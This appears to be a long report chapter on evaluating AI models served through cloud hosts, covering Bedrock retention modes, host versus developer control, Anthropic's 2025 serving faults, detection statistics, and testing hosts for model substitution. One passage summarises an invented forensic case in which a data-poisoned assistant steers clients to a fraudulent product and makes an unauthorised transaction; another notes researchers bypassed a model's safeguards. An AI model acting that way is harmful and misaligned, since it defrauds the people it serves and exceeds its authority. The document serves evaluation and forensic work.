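A Bedrock customer chooses a retention mode for its account or for a single project. The mode limits what the customer allows AWS to do with the customer's prompts and the model's answers. The table is based on the November 2026 version of AWS's *Data retention*.

| Mode | What AWS keeps | Who may review it |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | Nothing | Nobody |
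| `default` | Whatever the model's own policy requires | AWS, for safety and abuse prevention, without human review |
| `aws_review` | Prompts and answers for up to 30 days, if the model requires review | AWS, including its staff |
| `provider_data_share` (legacy) | The same as `aws_review` | AWS only; the developer receives nothing |

A fifth setting, `inherit`, passes the choice up from the project to the account, or from the account to the model's default.

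Each model has its own minimum requirement. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts `none`, so AWS keeps nothing from it even when the account allows review. Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 require `aws_review`, so Bedrock rejects requests to them from accounts set to `none` or `default`. Fable is Anthropic's most capable line of generally available models. The related Mythos line has fewer restrictions and is open only to approved partners.

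AWS describes human review in two slightly different ways. According to *Data retention*, AWS staff may review any request to a Fable model. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, though AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for automated checks. An evaluator with sensitive test questions should plan for the broader review described in *Data retention*.

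Other developers have different requirements. For most of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, again for up to 30 days. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are exempt. An evaluation contract therefore needs to name the model and the mode, because a promise about "data on Bedrock" is too vague.

### The changes of 2026 in order

AWS rewrote these rules several times in 2026, so pages from different weeks contradict each other. In April, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* still described misuse detection as fully automated, with no human access to prompts or answers. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, found that the AWS service terms of 1 June allowed AWS to store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days.

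On 9 June, AWS launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Bedrock with a new condition that customers choose `provider_data_share`, which let AWS pass their prompts and the models' answers to Anthropic for 30 days of retention and human review. AWS warned that the data would leave its security boundary. Anthropic's reason was that some patterns of misuse are not visible in a single exchange. The mid-June version of AWS's *Data retention* still listed `provider_data_share` as the only permitted mode for both models.

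Chris Farris of the cloud security firm Securosis argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between customers and model developers. He also noticed that AWS and Anthropic described the storage differently. AWS said the data left its boundary, while Anthropic said in a support article that retained data from Bedrock stayed in the customer's AWS environment. Farris thought both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data where AWS stored it.

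The models were available for only three days. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 12 June, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to both, citing a US export-control directive. Fable 5 returned to Bedrock on 1 July. That day, Classmethod sent a request from the Tokyo Region and got an error that the model did not accept the `default` mode. Classmethod could not identify the cause, but AWS's later documentation states that the setting applies to each Region separately, which would explain the error.

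By 1 September, AWS no longer required customers to share data with Anthropic. When it launched Fable 5.1, AWS asked for `aws_review` instead, under which its own staff do the reviewing. Its November documentation states that Bedrock does not share content with developers "today". AWS made the switch between mid-June and 1 September, but its *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* has no entry, up to 24 August, for the start or end of data sharing.

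In the October version of AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic decided which Claude customers could have zero retention on models that normally require data retention. By late November the process had changed, and customers applied through AWS and qualified through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme that AWS and Anthropic built together.

These details affect how independent a test is. In June, Anthropic could have read an evaluator's questions to Fable 5 on Bedrock, but since September at the latest, only AWS has been able to. The European Commission's power over a developer's logs would therefore be of little use on Bedrock.

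However, the contract permits more than the current practice. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* still allow Anthropic to retain and review data from "Covered Models", its name for models under stricter rules, even when customers use them on a cloud platform. An evaluator that relies on Anthropic not seeing its tests would want AWS to confirm this in writing and give notice of any change.

### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic's own service on AWS

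For Claude, the large cloud platforms differ most in whether the host or the developer operates the service.

| Service | Who operates it | Who holds prompts and logs | Whose filters and abuse checks apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Anthropic's safeguards and AWS's abuse detection |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Google | Anthropic's safeguards and Google's abuse monitoring |
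| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic; Azure provides the customer's own monitoring | Anthropic's |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic; AWS has billing and identity data | Anthropic's |

Google's arrangement is the closest to Bedrock's. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google handles the data, the usage limits and the billing. Anthropic's terms state that the company has no access to customers' instances on Bedrock or Google's platform through the technology it supplies, apart from its rights over Covered Models. Google Cloud uses its own abuse monitoring to enforce Anthropic's terms, and keeps Fable 5 prompts and answers for up to 30 days. It also requires each project to accept an Advanced AI Safety Addendum before using the model. An evaluator who wanted to examine this deployment would have to ask Google.

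The filters on Bedrock and Google Cloud come from two companies. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's usage policy and real-time classifiers apply to all traffic on these models, wherever customers use them. Anthropic can't enter the Bedrock accounts, so its classifiers presumably come with the software it delivers. Turning off every filter for a test could therefore require permission from Anthropic and work by AWS.

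On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic runs Claude itself, so it can offer an evaluator far more than it can on Bedrock. But the evaluator can't choose the machines for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 can run on Azure, but all the Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's own infrastructure, even for customers who buy them from Microsoft. Defining the scope as Azure's machines would therefore leave out the most capable models in the catalogue. Anthropic asks customers who report a problem to quote two request numbers, one from each company, so it would help an evaluator to record both for every test.

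It is less clear where the flagged prompts go. Based on Microsoft's documentation, InfoQ (2026) reported in July that prompts flagged for Anthropic's safety team could leave Azure even when the model ran there. A consultant said a large Dutch bank had banned Claude on Foundry for this reason. Anthropic now says it keeps this content on Azure. For many other developers' models on Foundry, Microsoft itself manages the hosting and the API and acts as the data processor, the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf.

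Claude Platform on AWS reverses Bedrock's division of control, because the developer runs its own service inside the host's cloud. AWS (2026) stated in its launch notice of 11 May that Anthropic processes customer data outside AWS's security boundary. This means that AWS doesn't control the processing, though it could still happen on AWS machines. In June, AWS warned that data might not reside in AWS. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* now says that the company uses AWS infrastructure, but may process data elsewhere for workspaces (a customer's separate project areas) created before 18 September 2026.

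For an evaluator, this service is like Alder's API on Birch's servers. Anthropic could give the evaluator access to the software and the logs, but not the data centre. An access agreement covering "Claude on AWS machines" would include Bedrock and the newer workspaces but might miss some of the older ones. A functional definition that named Claude Platform on AWS would cover all its workspaces and exclude Bedrock.

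### Testing as an ordinary customer

An evaluator without an agreement can still open an account and send questions. On a cloud platform, the evaluator must then follow at least two sets of rules, because Anthropic's terms require customers to obey both Anthropic's policies and the cloud company's.

Tests for dangerous abilities look like misuse because they consist of requests an attacker might make. AWS looks for violations of its own terms and the model developer's. If it finds a possible violation, it may email the account holder with questions. It can suspend access to one model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply. An evaluator that runs 500 hacking tasks from its everyday account could also lose access to Bedrock for its other work, so using a separate account and watching the inbox closely are sensible precautions. Some tests need legal advice first.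 If AWS detects apparent child sexual abuse material in images, it may block the request, review the image and report it to the authorities.

Filters can also change which model answers. When AWS launched Fable 5, it said that Opus 4.8 would instead answer harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health. If the safeguards redirect 60 of an evaluator's 100 biology questions, the score mostly measures Opus 4.8. The score is still useful evidence of how the service performs for customers, but poor evidence of what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. Mythos 5 is the same model without those safeguards, but ordinary customers can't get access to it.

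The safeguards changed during the export-control episode. According to Classmethod's account of Anthropic's explanation, Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards before the US government stepped in. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The model kept its name, but results from 10 June and 2 July come from services with different safeguards. The episode also shows that a host's researchers can find serious faults in a developer's model.

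Confidentiality can restrict both the questions an evaluator submits and the data it sees. An evaluator may have secret questions, such as ones about biological weapons, that it doesn't want AWS's reviewers to read. Zero retention would help, but Anthropic offers it to eligible customers for their own internal business applications, so an outside evaluator may not qualify. The evaluator also can't see what other customers asked, although real conversations are often the best evidence of how a service fails. A deployer could share its own logs, subject to its duties to the people in them. In June, InfoQ quoted a healthcare customer who had the necessary privacy contract with AWS but didn't know how to get one with Anthropic.

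*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes reducing the legal risk through "safe harbours", in which AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith. Neither AWS's abuse-detection rules nor Anthropic's policy on Covered Models contains an exception for such research.

Even a generous promise from a developer would have limited effect on Bedrock, because a company can waive only its own rights. If Anthropic promised not to act against researchers, AWS could still suspend their accounts under its own terms. Likewise, Anthropic's usage policy would still apply if AWS made the promise. Anthropic also disclaims responsibility for the marketplace platforms in its terms, so researchers have little reason to expect its help in a dispute with AWS.

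It is safer for an evaluator to get written permission from both Amazon and Anthropic before testing starts. The permission should cover whether the evaluator may try to defeat the model's safeguards and whether it may publish scores comparing services. Permission to test Claude's answers should not be taken to include attempts to break into Bedrock itself, which could put other customers' data at risk.

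### Who holds the records after an incident

Access also matters after something has gone wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented case in which a financial advice firm uses another company's model in an assistant that can look up documents and carry out transactions. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes a transaction that nobody authorised.

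The firm has the prompts, the document store, the records of tool use and the logs of its policy checks. It can show that the suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. The developer has the weights and the training data, and traces the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, a finding that Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate as high confidence. The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. By the time it investigates, the developer has updated the model, so the regulator can reach only a low-confidence conclusion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose the facts and the ratings, so the case illustrates their argument but doesn't test it.

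They also rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears. The records that disappear fastest are often not kept. Training data and other durable records usually stay with the developer, where the firm that first noticed the harm cannot access them.

The case has no separate cloud host. If the firm had used the model through Bedrock and kept its own document store, the records would be divided roughly as follows. The order is adapted from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, and AWS's share is based on AWS documentation.

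| Record | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in the chips' memory | AWS | Lost within or between requests |
| Full text given to the model | The firm, if it logs requests; AWS, for models that require retention | Up to 30 days at AWS |
| Bedrock's internal logs | AWS | As long as AWS keeps them |
| Document store and records of tool use | The firm | The store changes with every update |
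| The copy of the model that answered | AWS | Until AWS replaces it |
| Original weights and training data | The developer | The most durable |

The developer can investigate much less than in the original case. It can still search the training data for poisoned examples, but it can't see the conversations or examine the copy of the model that produced them. AWS has that copy and may have the conversations, but it normally lacks the training data, so neither company could complete the investigation alone.

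How many prompts survive also depends on when the firm discovers the steering. Suppose the assistant used Fable 5.2, the steering began on 1 March and the firm discovered it on 15 April. AWS's retained prompts would go back to 16 March at the earliest, and prompts from the first 15 days would survive only in the firm's own logs. With Opus 4.8, AWS would have kept no prompts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, which should improve the firm's logs where that rule applies.

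Their main proposal for the regulator's problem is "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an answer and the exact model, settings and documents behind it. On Bedrock, no single company could supply this link. AWS would have to certify which copy of the model produced the answer and with what settings, the developer would have to confirm that this copy matched the model it delivered, and the firm would have to record what its document store contained at that moment.

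## Anthropic's 2025 faults: one model on three kinds of hardware

Even a certificate that AWS runs exactly the weights Anthropic delivered would not guarantee that the service works properly. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems around the weights made some of Claude's answers worse. The fullest record, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), is unusually detailed, but outsiders can't check its figures because only Anthropic had the traffic records.

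Anthropic ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). It sold access through its own API, Bedrock and Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for AI models. Each kind of chip needs its own adjustments to the serving software. Anthropic aimed for equally good answers on all of them. It has not published which chips served which customers.

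### The three faults

| Fault | Models and dates on Anthropic's own service | Bedrock and Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix began 4 September and reached all servers by 16 September | Both affected; fix complete on Vertex AI by 16 September and on Bedrock by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Not affected |
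| Error in choosing tokens | Haiku 3.5, 25 or 26 August–4 September; possibly Opus 3 (until 12 September) and Sonnet 4 | Not affected |

The first fault involved the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a window of a million tokens. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic does not explain why the long-context servers handled short requests badly.

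The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. A feature meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The software developer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's first notice, which dated the problem with Opus 4.1 from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August. A short evaluation could have started and finished within those 56.5 hours.

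The third fault was in the step that picks each token. The serving software discards the tokens with low probabilities and draws at random from the rest. To do this, it has to rank the tokens, which is awkward on TPUs because the model is spread over many chips. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers. Probabilities of 0.400 and 0.401, for example, become the same number in the 16-bit format but remain different in the 32-bit one. Two operations could therefore rank different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes discarded the token that really was.

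Anthropic had noticed dropped tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code, believed it had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. The bug sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). The quality of an evaluator's results could therefore have depended on how many other customers were using the service at that moment.

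Anthropic's list of affected models changed as it investigated. On 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, named Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as affected by what appears to be the token-choice error. Anthropic added Opus 3 three days later. By 17 September it called Sonnet 4 only a possible case because its engineers could not reproduce the error there. The notice listed only Anthropic's own services, although the routing error had also reached Bedrock and Vertex AI. An evaluator who had tested Sonnet 4 on Bedrock in August might have read the notice and wrongly ruled out any effect of the routing error on the results.

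### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the model by hand and release each change to a small group first. These checks did not reveal the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It can write a broken line of code, run it, fix it, and still pass a benchmark that scores only the finished program.

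The evaluations were also noisy, so a small drop in a score was hard to distinguish from chance. The complaints did not help much at first, because the symptoms and their frequency differed between platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the rise to that day's load-balancing change.

Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis. They restrict when Anthropic's engineers can read customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not look at many of the failed exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. An outside evaluator can help because it owns its test questions and can share the bad answers without exposing anyone else's data. It would need to save each complete exchange with the time and request number.

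Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. He thought Anthropic was relying too heavily on evaluations. His criticism is fair for the compiler bug, because Anthropic's test code gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs, so comparing the two could expose the bug without a benchmark. But the bug also came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so a unit test might have passed while customers were getting bad answers. No test of token selection would have caught the routing error.

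Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one, and it promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### What 200 questions would have found

Suppose an evaluator sent 200 questions to Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API in mid-August, when the routing error affected 0.8% of requests. If every misrouted request produced a bad answer and the requests were independent, the chance of at least one bad answer would be 1 − 0.992²⁰⁰, or about 80%. But the expected number would be only 200 × 0.008 = 1.6.

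That is too few to show up in a score. If Sonnet 4 normally gets 80% of the questions right, the fault lowers its average score to about 79.4%. The standard error of a 200-question score, which measures how much it varies by chance, is about 2.8 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator would need roughly 60,000 questions on the faulty service and as many on a healthy one. The evaluator would probably receive a bad answer and take it for one of the model's ordinary mistakes.

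The same calculation gives very different results for other platforms and dates. The postmortem does not say which platform its 0.8% and 16% figures cover, but they appear to describe Anthropic's own service.

| Service and time | Sonnet 4 requests misrouted | Expected number in 200 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, from 5 August | 0.8% | 1.6 | 80% |
| Anthropic's API, worst hour on 31 August | 16% | 32 | Almost 100% |
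| Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 0.36 | 30% |
| Vertex AI, 27 August–16 September | Below 0.0004% | Below 0.0008 | Below 0.1% |

In the worst hour, the expected score would have fallen from 80% to about 67%, which an evaluator could hardly miss. The following week, the same test might have shown nothing unusual.

These figures assume that each request was routed independently, but Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. In the extreme case, the first request decides the server for all 200. The chance of seeing any bad answers then falls from 80% to 0.8%, but an evaluator whose first request goes to the wrong server gets 200 of them. Out of 1,000 evaluators, about 992 would report a healthy model and 8 a badly degraded one, even though the average is still 1.6 bad answers per evaluator.

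A more realistic evaluator might hold 20 conversations of 10 questions each. If each conversation stays on one server, the chance of getting any bad answers is about 15%, and they come in groups of 10. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions in each conversation and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same conversation. With *m* = 10 and complete correlation, 200 questions provide as much information as 20 independent ones. An evaluator who ignores this will report a margin of error that is much too small.

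Starting a new session for each question, and spreading the sessions over different accounts and hours, would give an evaluator a better estimate of the average, but it would hide how bad the service was for people whose requests kept going to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic does not say whether this stickiness followed the conversation, the account or the connection, so an evaluator would have to ask. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the routing error had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

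### Claims about one platform and one date

If a system is defined by its weights, Sonnet 4 was the same system throughout these weeks, even while some customers received corrupted answers. Naming the platform in the report would have helped, since two of the faults affected only Anthropic's own service. The report would also have needed dates, because Opus 4.1 on Anthropic's API was a different service on 26 August than on 24 August.

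A test of Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API on 20 August therefore supports a claim about that service on that day, and about Bedrock only if somebody has checked that the two behave alike. The developer's own service isn't always the better reference. In the last week of August, two faults affected Anthropic's service but not Bedrock or Vertex AI, so an evaluator who compared the platforms and assumed that Anthropic's was correct would have wrongly blamed Amazon or Google for the differences.

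An equivalence check could send the same prompts to each platform and compare the next-token probabilities, which reveals small differences much faster than comparing scores. It would probably have exposed the corrupted output, but it might have missed the token-choice error if the service reported the probabilities from before the faulty step. To catch the routing error, its prompts would have to go through the same routing as customers' requests.

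The company that runs the service can compare its hardware directly. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), Tibo of OpenAI describes how the company investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI ran evaluations on each type of hardware it used, found slight performance problems on some older machines and removed those machines. It also built tools that trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that handled it. An evaluator could ask for an access agreement under which it is told which hardware handled each of its requests. It could then group its results by machine without entering a data centre.

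Equivalence has to be checked again after every significant change, including a repair. Anthropic's repaired service was not quite the same as the one before the fault. It used an exact method in place of the faulty shortcut, and Anthropic warned that this might slightly alter which tokens the model could choose.

### Whether this matters for tests of dangerous abilities

The faults made Claude perform worse, whereas a test for dangerous abilities measures how capable a model can be. An evaluator who gives the model ten attempts at a hacking task and counts only the best one will get nearly the same result if 0.8% of requests go wrong. For such a test, running the weights on one well-checked set of machines may be more informative than sampling every platform.

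That argument works less well for long tasks. If an agent calls the model 200 times per attempt, and each call independently has a 0.8% chance of going wrong, about 80% of attempts will contain at least one bad call. Claude may recover from a bad call, but sticky routing could spoil an entire attempt. This is dangerous because the evaluator might conclude that a model cannot do something it can do on a healthy server.

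Tests of safeguards are even more vulnerable to such faults, because the failures they measure are rare. Suppose a model normally gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect 80 of those 10,000, and if one of the 80 produced an additional harmful answer, the rate would double. Anthropic did not report that any of the faults weakened Claude's refusals, but the possibility is a reason to check.

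### Similar incidents in 2026

In March and April 2026, Claude Code got worse again, but this time Anthropic's API and the systems that run the model were unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. An evaluator who tested the same models through the API with their own settings would have missed all three.

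The deletion bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so an automated benchmark that never paused would not have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal to Anthropic, also made the bug harder for staff to reproduce. The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing before Anthropic ran broader evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the public version. OpenAI had required this of all its employees during the Codex investigation. Outside evaluators with access to a developer's internal version therefore still need to test the public one.

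There is less evidence about OpenAI's 2026 incidents. IsDown, which collects companies' status notices, reported in *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) that on 14 August OpenAI was investigating incomplete, malformed or unexpected answers from GPT-5.6 Terra. IsDown put the duration at about 11 hours and gave no cause.

Later that month, ChatGPT users complained that they had selected GPT-5.6 but received answers from the smaller GPT-5.5-mini. One user in the forum thread *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* posted details of a 23 August request that showed this substitution, and reported that no notice had appeared. *August 26 Update*, another user's post, says OpenAI acknowledged and fixed a fault that had sent about 3% of turns in the Pro and Thinking modes to the smaller model. If that figure is right, an evaluator who asked 200 questions in those modes would have received about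 six answers from the wrong model.

Some substitutions may be deliberate. In the closing reply to a third thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), what appears to be OpenAI's support team told users that account activity could temporarily limit access to certain models, even on a paid plan, but would not describe the checks involved. Safety tests can look like misuse to OpenAI, as they can on Bedrock, so an evaluator should ask OpenAI to exempt its account from these limits and to record which model produced each answer.

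## Open-weight models served by many hosts

Anthropic found its 2025 faults by examining serving software that it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model often doesn't control the serving software, because any company with enough hardware can load the published weights into its own and sell access under the same model name. An outside evaluator can download and examine the weights, but customers use the host's copy, and the evaluator can't tell from a few answers whether that copy behaves the same way.

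### Moonshot's Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, noticed that its Kimi K2 model worked better on some hosts than on others. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that customers had no easy way to check this, so the company released an open-source test, the K2 Vendor Verifier. The company wanted customers to choose a host by how well the model ran there, as well as by cost and speed.

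The test focuses on tool calls, the structured messages a model outputs to make a program do something, such as look up the weather. According to *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, part of the documentation for the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, the test sends Moonshot's own prompts to the host and compares the replies with those recorded from Moonshot's API. It checks whether the model called a tool and what the call contained. If the weather tool expects a field named "city" and the model sends one named "town", the call fails.

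Serving software can greatly affect a model's results. In the benchmark's 4,000 requests to Moonshot's API, Kimi K2 made 1,286 tool calls, all in the required format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to repeat this on vLLM, open-source serving software that hosts can use. The first results were far worse. The model was the same, so the likely cause was the software or its settings. This was one engineer's installation, though, and does not measure the gap between commercial hosts.

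Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside its K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had been reporting odd benchmark scores since the release of K2 Thinking. Many of these cases came from wrong decoding parameters, the settings that control how randomly a model picks each token, so Moonshot enforced the right values in its own API. It then found a stark difference between its API and another company's on one benchmark, tested various hosts, and concluded that the problem was widespread. Users who get a bad answer from a host can't tell whether the model or the host is at fault, and Moonshot feared that they would lose trust in open models.

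The new verifier has six parts.

| Test | What the model or host must do | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Enforce the required settings | Wrong decoding parameters |
| OCRBench | Read text in images | A broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics with very long answers | Memory bugs and damage from compression that short tests miss |
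| Tool calls | Call tools at the right times and in the right format | Errors that build up when an agent works |
| SWE-Bench | Complete whole coding tasks | Faults in long work as an agent |

A host has to pass the first test before the others begin. Moonshot has published the code for all of them except SWE-Bench, which needs a separate isolated environment. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

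The announcement is good evidence that Moonshot found gaps. It gives little evidence of their size, because it lists scores for Moonshot's own API, such as 98.4 on AIME 2025, but none for other hosts.

Moonshot can't access a host's machines or order it to fix a fault, so it relies on publicity and cooperation. It has promised a public leaderboard of hosts. It gives hosts early access to new models so that they can check their systems before customers use them. It also works with the developers of vLLM and two similar programs to fix the underlying faults. This last measure may be the most effective, because a fix in shared software reaches every host that installs the update. But a host can ignore a poor score and keep selling the model. The developer of a closed model has more leverage, because a host needs its permission to run the model.

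Moonshot also sells its own access to Kimi, so it competes with the hosts it grades. None of the six tests covers refusals or filters, so a host could get a perfect score and still answer harmful requests that Moonshot's own service would block.

### How much hosts differ

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compares hosts across many open-weight models. Its data cover October to December 2025 and come from AI Ping, a service that measures hosts and routes customers' requests among them. AI Ping listed 29 hosts at the time. Of these, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and 23 offered the newer DeepSeek-V3.1.

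For popular models, most listed prices were within 5% of the developer's own price, but speeds differed far more between hosts, and the developer's service was not always the fastest. Some hosts accepted less text at a time than others. Performance also changed between a model's first and last weeks in the sample, usually for the better, so a single old measurement is a poor guide to current performance.

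Reliability varied too. Some hosts handled more than a million requests and responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of them, while others responded slowly to nearly 5% with less traffic. Li and colleagues do not publish their threshold for "slow", so outsiders can't reproduce these rates. When a request failed, some hosts reported success and returned an empty answer, which could distort a safety test. If 40 of an evaluator's 500 harmful requests fail this way, and the evaluator's software counts blank answers as refusals, the host's measured refusal rate will be up to 8 percentage points too high.

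Older models stayed in use after their successors appeared. An evaluator who tests only the newest release on the developer's own service would therefore miss many of the systems people use.

Several of the researchers work for QingCheng.AI, which runs AI Ping and benefits if customers believe that hosts differ and that routing helps. The paper discloses this. It estimates that routing cut the cost of a set of requests to the model Qwen3-32B by 37.8% compared with official prices, and raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%. The study does not measure answer quality, so neither comparison shows that the routed answers were as good. It also does not check that hosts with the same model name run the same weights. The study supports the claim that hosts differ in speed, capacity and error handling, but an evaluator can't use it to argue that one host's answers are less accurate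 or less safe than another's.

### A service as a list of properties

Li and colleagues define a hosted service as a tuple, or ordered list:

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

Eight entries describe each service: the model variant, the host, the protocol (the format of requests and answers), the context limit, the price, the speed, the reliability and the time of measurement. Two services count as the same only if every entry matches. This is close to a functional definition of the inspected system, but it was designed for customers choosing a host. An evaluator also needs the filters, F, and the system prompt, I, because either can change an answer while the eight entries stay the same.

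| Entry | What an evaluator would record |
|---|---|
| v: variant | The exact version of the weights and the precision of their numbers |
| p: host | The company that runs the model, and the region |
| π: protocol | The API format, the available tools and the decoding parameters |
| W: context limit | The longest input that the endpoint really accepts |
| C: price | The price tier, if different tiers run differently |
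| L: speed | Response times during the test |
| R: reliability | Failed, blank and cut-off answers |
| t: time | The dates and hours of the test |
| F: filters (added) | Which filters check the input and output, and their settings |
| I: system prompt (added) | The full text, or the host's statement that there is none |

If a host switches on a new filter on the fifth day of a ten-day evaluation, the evaluator should not average the results from before the change with those from after it.

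Most agreements could leave out price, since it rarely affects an answer. Speed can decide whether an agent finishes a task before a time limit, but it hardly matters for single questions. Outsiders can measure speed and the context limit, but the host has to disclose entries they usually can't read, such as the system prompt.

Under a strict reading of the definition, each host's version of a model is a separate system. If a thorough evaluation takes 20 business days, repeating it on 23 hosts would take one team 460 business days, or nearly two years. A faster plan is to examine the weights in depth once, on the evaluator's own machines, and then check whether each host's copy behaves the same way.

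### How to test a model's identity with queries

Researchers call it "model substitution" when a host serves a different model from the one it names. The substitute may be a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. A host may do this to cut costs or cope with heavy demand.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) states the auditor's question formally. Let P_spec(y | x) be the probability that the named model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and let P_actual(y | x) be the same probability for the host's endpoint. The auditor starts from the hypothesis that the two are equal for every prompt and looks for evidence against it. Because a language model normally picks its tokens partly at random, the auditor has to send each prompt many times to the host and to a trusted reference copy, with the same settings, and compare the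 two distributions of answers.

For example, an auditor asks each endpoint 100 times to choose a colour from red, blue and green.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Host | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Expected from each if they behave alike | 50 | 35 | 15 |

The expected numbers are the averages of the two rows above them. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences from the expected numbers, each divided by the expected number:

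χ² = 2 × (10²/50 + 5²/35 + 5²/15) ≈ 8.8

If the two endpoints behaved alike, a value this large would occur only about 1.3% of the time. That is below the usual threshold of 5%, so the auditor concludes that they differ. With 50 answers from each endpoint in the same proportions, χ² would be about 4.4 and the probability about 11%, so the auditor would not have enough evidence to conclude that they differ. A host can therefore pass simply because the auditor collected too few answers.

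Auditors who test many hosts also need a stricter threshold for flagging any one of them. If 23 honest hosts each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one is wrongly flagged is about 69%.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this approach to hosted language models. The test compares whole passages of text by counting the positions at which they match. If passages from the same source match more often than passages from different sources, the sources probably differ. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (detection rate) of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking.

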